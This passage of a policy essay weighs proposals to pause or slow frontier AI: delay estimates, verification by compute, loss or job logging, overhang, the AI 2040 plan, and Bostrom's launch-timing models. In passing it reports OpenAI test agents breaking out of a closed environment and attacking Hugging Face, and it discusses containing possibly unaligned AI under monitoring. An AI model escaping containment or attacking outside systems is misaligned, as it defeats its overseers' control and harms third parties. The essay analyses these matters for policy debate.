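If he is right, a month of delay is more useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive than it was in 2023. This is one of the few places where the argument depends on a forecast. A government that waits for the most useful moment to pause has to know roughly when that is, and it risks pausing too late if it guesses wrong.

Amodei's proposals might not deliver the year or two he wants. Lifland estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

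| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has agreed to try the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland also estimates that delaying a single pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. His estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and the model behind them failed to predict the acceleration that METR found. Amodei would also let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would provide only a small part of the time he says he needs.

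Lifland supports letting the government block training, which he considers better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But the science of risk assessment is so immature that such decisions would become contested judgement calls. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* disagree among themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the same position in June, saying it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Other signatories go further, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment that the world is in "a deadly race" and has to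 coordinate to slow it down. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, worries that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

The Future of Life Institute's leaders object to the goal of self-improving AI, not just the speed of its development. Max Tegmark, its chair, accuses Anthropic of warning the public that self-improvement could cause human extinction while telling investors that it is a competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre, its chief executive, says most experts believe that letting AI systems build their own successors would cause people to lose control of them. He cites no survey for this, and the large surveys of researchers have not included the question. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 interviews with leading researchers, most of whom called the automation of AI research a severe risk, a much weaker claim than predicting that people will lose control.

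### Short timelines as a reason to keep going

Some people who expect AGI very soon see that as a reason not to slow down. They argue that if someone is about to build it, the right people should build it first. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states get there before them. On this view, the first country to build AGI may gain an advantage that others can't overcome, and a developer with a lead has time to stop and fix its mistakes.

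A near date strengthens this argument in one respect. A six-month pause is unlikely to decide who builds AGI if AGI is twenty years away, but it could use up the whole American lead if AGI is a year away. How long that lead is, and whether rivals would join a pause, are separate questions.

One serious weakness in the argument is that a lead is worth little if rivals can steal what it produces, so pushing the frontier forward before securing it may help the rival most. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a cybersecurity start-up, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. An intelligence service could presumably do more, and the theft of an automated researcher would wipe out the American advantage just when developers needed it for safety work.

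The other weakness is that arriving first helps only if the winner can control the system it builds. People who want to arrive first must therefore believe they can solve alignment before their rivals catch up, and Lifland doubts that they can. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, so the two disagree mainly about how much precaution is enough.

Others want to keep going because the benefits are close. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay means deaths that the cures would have prevented. But a one-year delay postpones the cures by one year whether AGI is due in 2028 or 2048. A nearer date changes only how soon those deaths happen and which people are still alive to benefit from the cures.

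In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause might prevent the world from ever building superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this unusual account, investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and cause an AI winter, a period when funding collapses, leaving slow improvements in chips as the only source of progress.

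In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this kind of worry bizarre. Grace compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. The history of AI also supports Grace's view. Earlier AI winters followed disappointing results, and the field still recovered. A pause on systems that worked too well would leave companies with enormous revenue from existing models and customers who wanted better ones. Investors who had borrowed heavily to build data centres could still lose a great deal, so wolajacy may be right that there would be a crash but is probably wrong that it would be permanent.

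### Why company leaders go on building

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a slowdown in September 2026, but their companies kept training more capable models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. They also answer to investors, and AI stocks fell in the week of the leaders' statements.

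Amodei argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by competing in it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

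Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to good practice and one to superintelligence, and that rivals join both. The harm from the second race outweighs the benefit of the first if even the best current practice falls far short of what superintelligence requires. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals commercially and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks nobody in that position should decide how fast the industry moves.

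The argument for a careful company to stay in the race to AGI depends on how much it speeds up its rivals, which its leaders are poorly placed to judge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds AGI first, and a careless rival has a 30% chance. If the careful company quits, the risk is 30%. If it stays and wins half the time, the risk falls to 20%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and raises both figures by half, to 15% and 45%, the overall risk is 30%, the same as if it had quit.

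Past attempts to start a more careful AI company are not encouraging. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI a few years later, partly over safety concerns. Each group may have been more careful than the company it distrusted, but each also added a strong competitor.

All this rests on the belief that someone else would build AGI anyway. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the view that if people can invent something, someone eventually will. Even if that is true, getting AGI later than 2027 could be much better. The belief also isn't always true. Scientists first cloned monkeys from ordinary body cells in 2018, and no one has credibly reported cloning a person since. The comparison is imperfect because nobody expects to make trillions of dollars from cloning people.

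The fatalists are mostly right that if one company stopped alone, someone else would build AGI anyway. Its rivals would probably reach the same point within months, although the delay might be longer if Anthropic really has accelerated more than the others. But the argument is circular when applied to the whole group. If each of four companies builds only because the other three will, an agreement that bound all four would remove that reason. Other developers, including Chinese ones, would remain, but the four could not say that stopping was beyond their control.

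Some people doubt that these companies would ever agree. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would never slow down. Musk endorsed a slowdown three months later, but endorsing one is much easier than carrying it out, so Giansiracusa may still be right.

A better test of the leaders' sincerity is whether they support laws that would bind everyone. A company that continues only because of its rivals should want strict rules for every company. Anthropic's record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute says the company refused to back a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. But in November 2026, Amodei proposed federal rules with compulsory outside testing, said states should be free to go further in most areas, and opposed weakening companies' liability for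 harm.

### What a near date adds

Suppose the risk over the next year is the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance that it then goes disastrously wrong. Three people with different views would get these results:

| View | Chance it arrives within a year | Chance of disaster if it does | Risk over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and dangerous | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Near but probably safe | 33% | 2% | 0.7% |
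| Probably later but dangerous | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

The first row is close to Christiano's view. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. The 5% in the last row is roughly Erdil's estimate spread evenly over three years.

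The person in the second row has a much shorter timeline than the person in the third but puts the risk only about a quarter as high. A near date is therefore a poor argument for stopping unless there is also reason to think that the system would be dangerous and that developers aren't ready. Even the person in the first row should support a pause only if people would use it to lower the 50% risk.

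For someone who accepts those claims, a near date changes what is worth trying. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down. Jurkovic argues that if the leading company wouldn't solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe would often require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months. Most campaigners' plans would take longer than that to work. Jurkovic suggests that they instead persuade the companies to act without waiting for government, or press California for a law or an executive order, and includes federal lobbying only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens within six months.

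## Would a pause started now buy usable time?

A two-year pause that began in January 2027 could give people less than two more years to make AI safe. If it left out a developer close to the frontier, that developer would catch up. If it collapsed after six months, most of the planned research would be unfinished. Even a pause that formally covered every developer would fail if secret projects advanced faster than safety research did.

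### Would China pause?

Most companies at the frontier are American, so an American law could stop most frontier development. How long the United States could stop alone without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the leading models within months. Suppose the lead is eight months. Chinese companies working at their present pace would catch up in that time, and the American companies would then have to restart or fall behind. The pause might last a little longer, because followers learn partly by copying the leader and would have nothing new to copy. Either way, it would be far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks alignment needs.

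Other American officials share Bessent's view that the United States shouldn't stop, because China wouldn't. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump said "whoever wins with AI wins," as quoted in *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

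Chinese statements support the officials' claim. On 14 September, ten days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American discussion "fear-mongering", and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. The Chinese position had not visibly softened by December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, telling a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount".

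But the Chinese speakers were responding to American companies whose proposals were not very attractive to China. Amodei, for example, wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips. To Beijing, that can look like a request to stay behind, and the experts Qi interviewed said both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Their refusal is weaker evidence about how China would answer an offer that bound both countries equally, which a country that is behind has a reason to accept.

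Nobody has tested this, since the American president doesn't want a slowdown either. The September meeting led to steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. That is far short of a pause, but it suggests the two governments can agree on something. Before the meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rule out a deal, and that still seems about right.

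The best reply to the officials is that a pause can be conditional. The United States could offer to stop only if China stops too, and only for as long as inspectors can confirm it. If China refused, the United States would have lost little except what it spent preparing. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, so that a later government has the option. A conditional pause addresses the fear of stopping alone, but it works only if inspectors can tell whether the other side has stopped.

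### What inspectors would measure

Proposals for a pause usually limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 of them. Inspectors can find a building with that many chips from its electricity use.

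A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes it to rapid progress in algorithms. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that days earlier Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had put leading models at around 10²⁷.

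Better algorithms also make a fixed limit less effective over time. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that they account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the figure used earlier to illustrate Anthropic's threshold, that share means algorithms become about four to six times as efficient each year. A model that needs 32,000 chips today would then need between 5,500 and 8,600 in a year, and between 1,000 and 2,300 in two years. A pause should slow this, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but small experiments below the limit would remain legal. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit. Sacks objects that low limits burden small developers, and this objection gets stronger each time the limit falls.

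In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" Claude models need not include the largest. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, and more to match its successors. So compute limits can probably still catch the most capable models, but with a smaller margin than the limits' designers thought.

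Inspectors could instead measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Ten points is about eight months of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, and a limit on loss would have missed all of it. Such a limit might also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment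 risks.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job it runs on its chips, sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% under the scheme. Unlike a limit on the size of training runs, the scheme covers research on algorithms as well as training. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures would hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is still a large cut from 66%.

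Telling training apart from the running of finished models is the difficult part, because companies do much of their reinforcement learning by running a model many times and then training on its best attempts. An auditor who sees a chip running a finished model therefore can't assume that no training is going on, so the proposed logs record whether each job's output feeds back into training.

### Does a training ban require mass surveillance?

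At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He had previously favoured narrow technical rules but said AI companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. The pause would exempt specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and companies could keep selling access to existing models. They would use the pause to make those models more secure and help repair critical infrastructure.

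According to Constantin's *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026), Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

To enforce the pause that Hendrycks described today, a government would need to watch chip factories, large data centres and a few companies so that it could stop training runs that use tens of thousands of chips. This would be intrusive for the companies, but it wouldn't require anyone to read private messages or inspect homes, and governments already inspect nuclear plants and drug factories.

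Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer the pause lasts. If algorithms improve until a university laboratory can train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to know what is running on ordinary computers in thousands of buildings. The government could instead try to stop the ideas from spreading. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its latest scenario, wants security clearances for advanced AI researchers and criminal penalties for sharing what they know, as governments have long had for some military radar technology. A co-author replied that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

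*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that restricts dangerous research as well as large training runs. Compute limits alone would leave that research unrestricted, but restricting it takes away more liberty. People who want an indefinite pause should say how much of this restriction they would accept in the pause's tenth year, when inspecting data centres may no longer be enough.

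### What happens when the pause ends?

An overhang is a stock of unused chips and ideas that builds up while developers can't train new models. The overhang objection to a pause is that developers would use the whole stock as soon as the pause ended, so capabilities would jump and people would have less time to react to each new model than if there had been no pause.

A simple model shows how much is at stake. Suppose a share *f* of normal progress continues to accumulate during a pause of *T* years, and developers can use all of it on the first day afterwards. Then:

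real delay = (1 − *f*) × *T*

jump at the end = *f* × *T* years of progress

| Share of progress that accumulates | Real delay from a two-year pause | Jump when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 years | None |
| 25% | 1.5 years | 6 months of progress |
| 50% | 1 year | 1 year of progress |
| 100% | None | 2 years of progress |

In the bottom row, the pause is worse than no pause, because AGI arrives when it would have anyway and safety researchers spend two years with only old models to study.

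The share is unlikely to be that high. Researchers learn which ideas work at scale by training large models, so they can't store up two years of finished methods. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they had no new models to train. This second argument is weak for the kind of pause Hendrycks wants, because companies that can still sell their existing models will keep buying chips to run them. It is also weak for Dean and Larsen's scheme, because a company that has moved chips from research to serving customers can move them back. Raising the research share from 20% to 66% would more than triple the company's research compute at once.

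The people who design a pause can reduce the overhang by limiting chip production, by stopping research on algorithms, as Christiano proposes, or by lifting the pause gradually so that developers never have the whole stock available at once. Gradual lifting is probably the most practical of these, but it works only if the agreement ends as its designers intended. If it collapses in a dispute, developers can use the whole stock immediately, and each side will expect the other to do so.

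### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with more than a dozen supplements on how to carry it out. It is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but it describes what its authors recommend and not what they expect. Superintelligence would have come in 2030 in this story, and an agreement between the United States and China delays it to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and *Executive summary* describes its opening steps. The plan goes roughly as follows:

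1. In the late 2020s, both governments declare what computing infrastructure they have. All new training stops while they negotiate.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres, then move them to licensed sites that the other side can inspect.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train new models under a limit on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time.
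4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside sealed data centres.
5. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them control over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Rodriguez and Cox write that even with this delay, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

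The design assumes that each side will cheat if it can. The proposal estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That would give safety researchers about a decade to finish their work first. One of the main reasons the proposal rejects a permanent halt, which it calls Plan S, is that the longer a halt lasts, the further a hidden project gets and the more likely the agreement is to fall apart.

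Kaplan's disclosure weakens the estimate of a decade. Suppose a country has a million H100s (an invented number) and hides 1.5% of them. Those 15,000 chips could carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months. The result would be something like a 2026 Claude model, not a superintelligence, and the country would need many more chips for the experiments that lead to anything better. Still, a commenter in backslashN's thread seems right to infer that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so the pause can't last as long. A secret project could also use the advances in algorithms that the plan makes public. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up on LessWrong, had already described the plan's modelling of covert projects as substantially uncertain.

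The plan's politics may be an even weaker point. By design, the American government in the story makes only good decisions. The agreement then has to survive for more than a decade, and the precedents Alexander cites are discouraging. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted much longer, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Alexander uses these cases to argue against a fifty-year pause, but the Iran deal is also an argument against a ten-year pause.

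The plan also requires containing AI systems that are as clever as the best people and may not be aligned. It relies on slow network connections, searches of everyone who enters or leaves, and constant monitoring by AI from other companies and countries. In July 2026, much weaker agents broke out of OpenAI's closed test environment. That is a reason to test one of the proposed sites long before anything depends on it, though it doesn't show that containment would fail, because OpenAI had built nothing like those sites.

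The plan assumes that governments act in the late 2020s, and the monitoring technology needs one or two years of development. In November, after the plan was published, several of its authors' colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, the technology would arrive too late unless a cruder pause came first.

One change critics have suggested is to let research on algorithms continue but restrict the supply of chips much more severely, which its proposer thinks could buy 15 to 30 years on its own. This would shrink the overhang and leave less hardware for anyone to hide, but it would also give up much of the growth that is supposed to make the plan attractive. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but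 governments also need something they can do if only part of it proves possible.

### Pausing now or pausing later

An early pause is easier to enforce, because dangerous training still needs large data centres, and it leaves a margin for error if AGI comes sooner than forecasters expect. A late pause lets researchers study systems closer to the dangerous ones, and perhaps use those systems to do the research. Amodei argues that we can learn far more from current models than from those of 2023, which implies that we may learn still more from the models of 2028. Plan A saves its longest pause for when AI reaches the level of the best people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice to move fast and then wait follows similar reasoning.

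The cost of waiting is that AGI may arrive before the pause begins. With the constant yearly chance from the earlier worked example, a government that can pause only once should wait *W* years only if the later pause would be at least 2^(*W*/*M*) times as useful as an immediate one, where *M* is the median wait for AGI. (That factor is one divided by the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived.)

| Median wait for AGI | How much more useful a pause must be if it starts in 2 years | If it starts in 5 years |
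|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 59% | 217% |
| 10 years | 15% | 41% |
| 24 years | 6% | 16% |

Someone whose median AGI forecast is 24 years away should delay a pause by two years if they expect even a small improvement in what researchers can learn during it. Someone with a 3-year median would need to expect a much larger improvement to justify the same delay, and to justify a five-year delay, the later pause would have to be more than three times as useful as one started now.

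These figures don't include the difficulty of enforcement. If waiting two years makes a pause a quarter less likely to work because algorithms have improved, the required improvements rise to 112%, 53% and 41%. For the person with the longest timeline, nearly all of the case against waiting comes from this difficulty rather than from the expected date of AGI. That person may still prefer to wait, because a pause now would let researchers study only systems very unlike the AGI of 2050, and the agreement might well collapse before AGI was close.

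Short timelines create a different problem if a properly verified pause takes two years to prepare. Someone with a 24-year median has time to build the inspection system before anyone stops. Someone with a 3-year median, who sees a 37% chance that AGI arrives before the system is ready, has to favour something like Lifland's plan to stop first and negotiate afterwards, even though that means gambling on how China responds.

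## Who gains and who loses if AGI is delayed?

Even a pause that worked as planned would leave some people worse off. About 170,000 people die every day, and if advanced AI could cure disease and ageing, each day of delay would deprive many of them of the chance of a much longer life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from this loss. Bostrom's earlier work did much to raise concern about superintelligence, but this paper compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

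The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, and leads to very different advice.

### Why a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence today or never build it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

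(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. About 0.07% of them die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. People who kept that death rate forever would live an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. The figure therefore assumes that superintelligence ends ageing for everybody. Bostrom considers it conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

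The 97% figure is easy to misuse. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that he picked the 1,400 figure "somewhat arbitrarily" and denies that the model shows a 97% risk is acceptable. The model calculates only the effect on life expectancy, and it leaves out the option most supporters of a pause want, which is to wait until a launch is safer.

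### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's next model includes that option. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. While they wait, safety research reduces the risk of a disastrous launch at a rate *k*. Life expectancy is highest if they launch when:

remaining risk = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*k* + *m*₀)

The calculation behind this uses *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400, *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%. Waiting another year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the gain equals the loss after about 9.5 years, when the risk is about 19%.

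| Safety progress (*k*) | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Wait, starting from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.8 years |

These figures agree with the paper's, which give a wait of 9.4 years when the risk falls by exactly 10% a year (*k* = 0.105). The wait is shorter if research barely reduces the risk, because people die while waiting for very little, and also if research reduces it quickly, because a long wait isn't needed.

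In the middle row, life expectancy is about 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, and the rest would then face a 19% chance of being killed by the launch. If the starting risk is 5%, it is already below the threshold in that row, so there is no reason to wait. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so on this view many researchers who take the danger seriously would have no reason to support a pause.

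The model overstates the harm of waiting, though, because it assumes a death rate of one in 40, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The rates differ because deaths are concentrated in old age, so people can have 40 years left on average while far fewer than one in 40 die this year. For people now alive, a rate of about 1% is more realistic over the next two decades. At that rate, the waits in the table become about 24, 18 and 7 years.

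Bostrom could reply that, besides ordinary deaths, other technologies may bring engineered pandemics or a major war, which superintelligence might help prevent. Including these dangers would again increase the expected harm from waiting, but someone would have to estimate by how much and justify the estimate.

The recommended wait depends on how much risk remains, so as long as safety research makes progress, the wait gets shorter each time someone repeats the calculation. This answers a commenter's worry that people who calculate a three-year wait now would get the same result next year, and so on forever.

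### How the forecast changes the delay

Bostrom's simplest timing model assumes that people could launch AGI today, but it can be extended to include a forecast of when AGI will become possible. Suppose the risk is 50% now and safety research reduces it at a rate of *k* = 0.1 from today, whether or not AGI exists yet. The best launch date is then 9.5 years away, and any years before AGI becomes possible count towards that wait.

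| AGI becomes possible in | Risk at that point | Further delay, with the paper's death rate | Further delay, with a 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 7.5 years | 16 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 4.5 years | 13 years |
| 10 years | 18% | None | 8 years |
| 15 years | 11% | None | 3 years |

Here a forecast does affect the decision. With the paper's death rate, the best time to launch AGI is in about nine and a half years. Someone who expects AGI in two years should therefore want a long delay, while someone who expects it in 15 should want no delay and should even want to speed AGI up, since it would otherwise arrive more than five years after the best date.

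All of this assumes that safety research makes steady progress before AGI exists. If researchers can learn very little until they have a nearly finished system to study, the 9.5 years begin only when that system arrives. The delay is then the same length in every row, whatever the forecast. People also die in the years before AGI, with no reduction in risk to offset the loss.

Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before AGI and a burst once researchers can test the real system. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, and until then safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year. When AGI arrives, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about three and a half months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best choice is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI becomes available, which covers the periods when risk falls at 70% and 25% a year.

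If that person could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to reach it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch a decade earlier. The paper therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it in full.

But the hurried plan gives up ten years of ordinary safety research. In the scenario, the extinction risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 16% if AGI arrived on schedule. These results also assume that life after AGI is twice as good and that people discount the future by 3% a year. Adding ten percentage points of extinction risk to get AGI ten years sooner is reasonable only if early deployment saves a great many of the people now alive.

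Nobody knows whether the burst of progress will happen, though Amodei's view that current AI systems are much more useful for alignment research than those of 2023 gives some support to the idea. A more serious problem is that all the risk in these models comes at launch, which implies that an AGI kept inside a laboratory is harmless. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so hurrying towards AGI could also make the danger arrive sooner.

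The advice also assumes that developers can stop when they reach that point. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead for safety work, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. That might be long enough for the first burst of safety work, but probably not for the year after it.

In another version of the model, developers don't know how risky their system is and have to find out by testing it. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The benefits are small partly because the tests in the model can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish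 a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### What if future people count?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that people should put safety ahead of speed, even though delay seems to cause an even greater loss on the impersonal view. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses more than ten trillion potential human lives.

The reason is that the future could be very long. If civilisation could last a billion years, starting it ten million years late would lose 1% of that time, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. So Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same standard, the hurried plan is far worse than waiting, because it adds ten percentage points to the risk of extinction to save a decade.

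The timing model can be extended to this view too. If each year of delay loses only a billionth of the future, and *k* is again 0.1, people should wait almost 180 years, until the risk from AGI is about one in a hundred million. That is too long, because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. With an invented background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait falls to 39 years, when the risk from AGI is about 1%. That would mean a pause of 37 years if AGI became possible in two years, or 24 years if it became possible in 15, so the forecast changes the length of the pause but the pause is long in both cases.

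*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these two kinds of risk against each other. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, presumably because a selfish developer might launch a safer system sooner.

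The impersonal view can sometimes favour going faster. According to Bostrom's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in an especially dangerous period, able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth might get humanity through that period sooner and raise its chances of long-run survival, even if it adds to the danger in the short term.

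In *Full speed ahead!*, a published reply to the 2026 paper, Häggström expresses shock that Bostrom, a founder of concern about extinction, would make a case for haste. The change is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom had already advised people who hold the person-affecting view to emphasise speed in the 2003 paper, since rapid progress might be the only way for them to live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper differs in which view it analyses in detail, and Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later.

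In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the person-affecting view is one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth examining separately, but that he wouldn't argue it is correct. Several readers found this defence inadequate because the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the assumption behind them.

One objection to the person-affecting view is that if every earlier generation had reasoned this way, each would have been willing to gamble everyone's future on a small chance of living much longer, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Defenders of the view can reply that the chance was never large enough to justify the gamble, but that would mean we exist only because no earlier generation had a better chance.

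Other readers doubted that people care much about distant generations. They pointed to falling birth rates, public debt and a study in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Critics replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Both sides have some evidence, and most people probably care somewhat about future generations, but less than the impersonal view requires.

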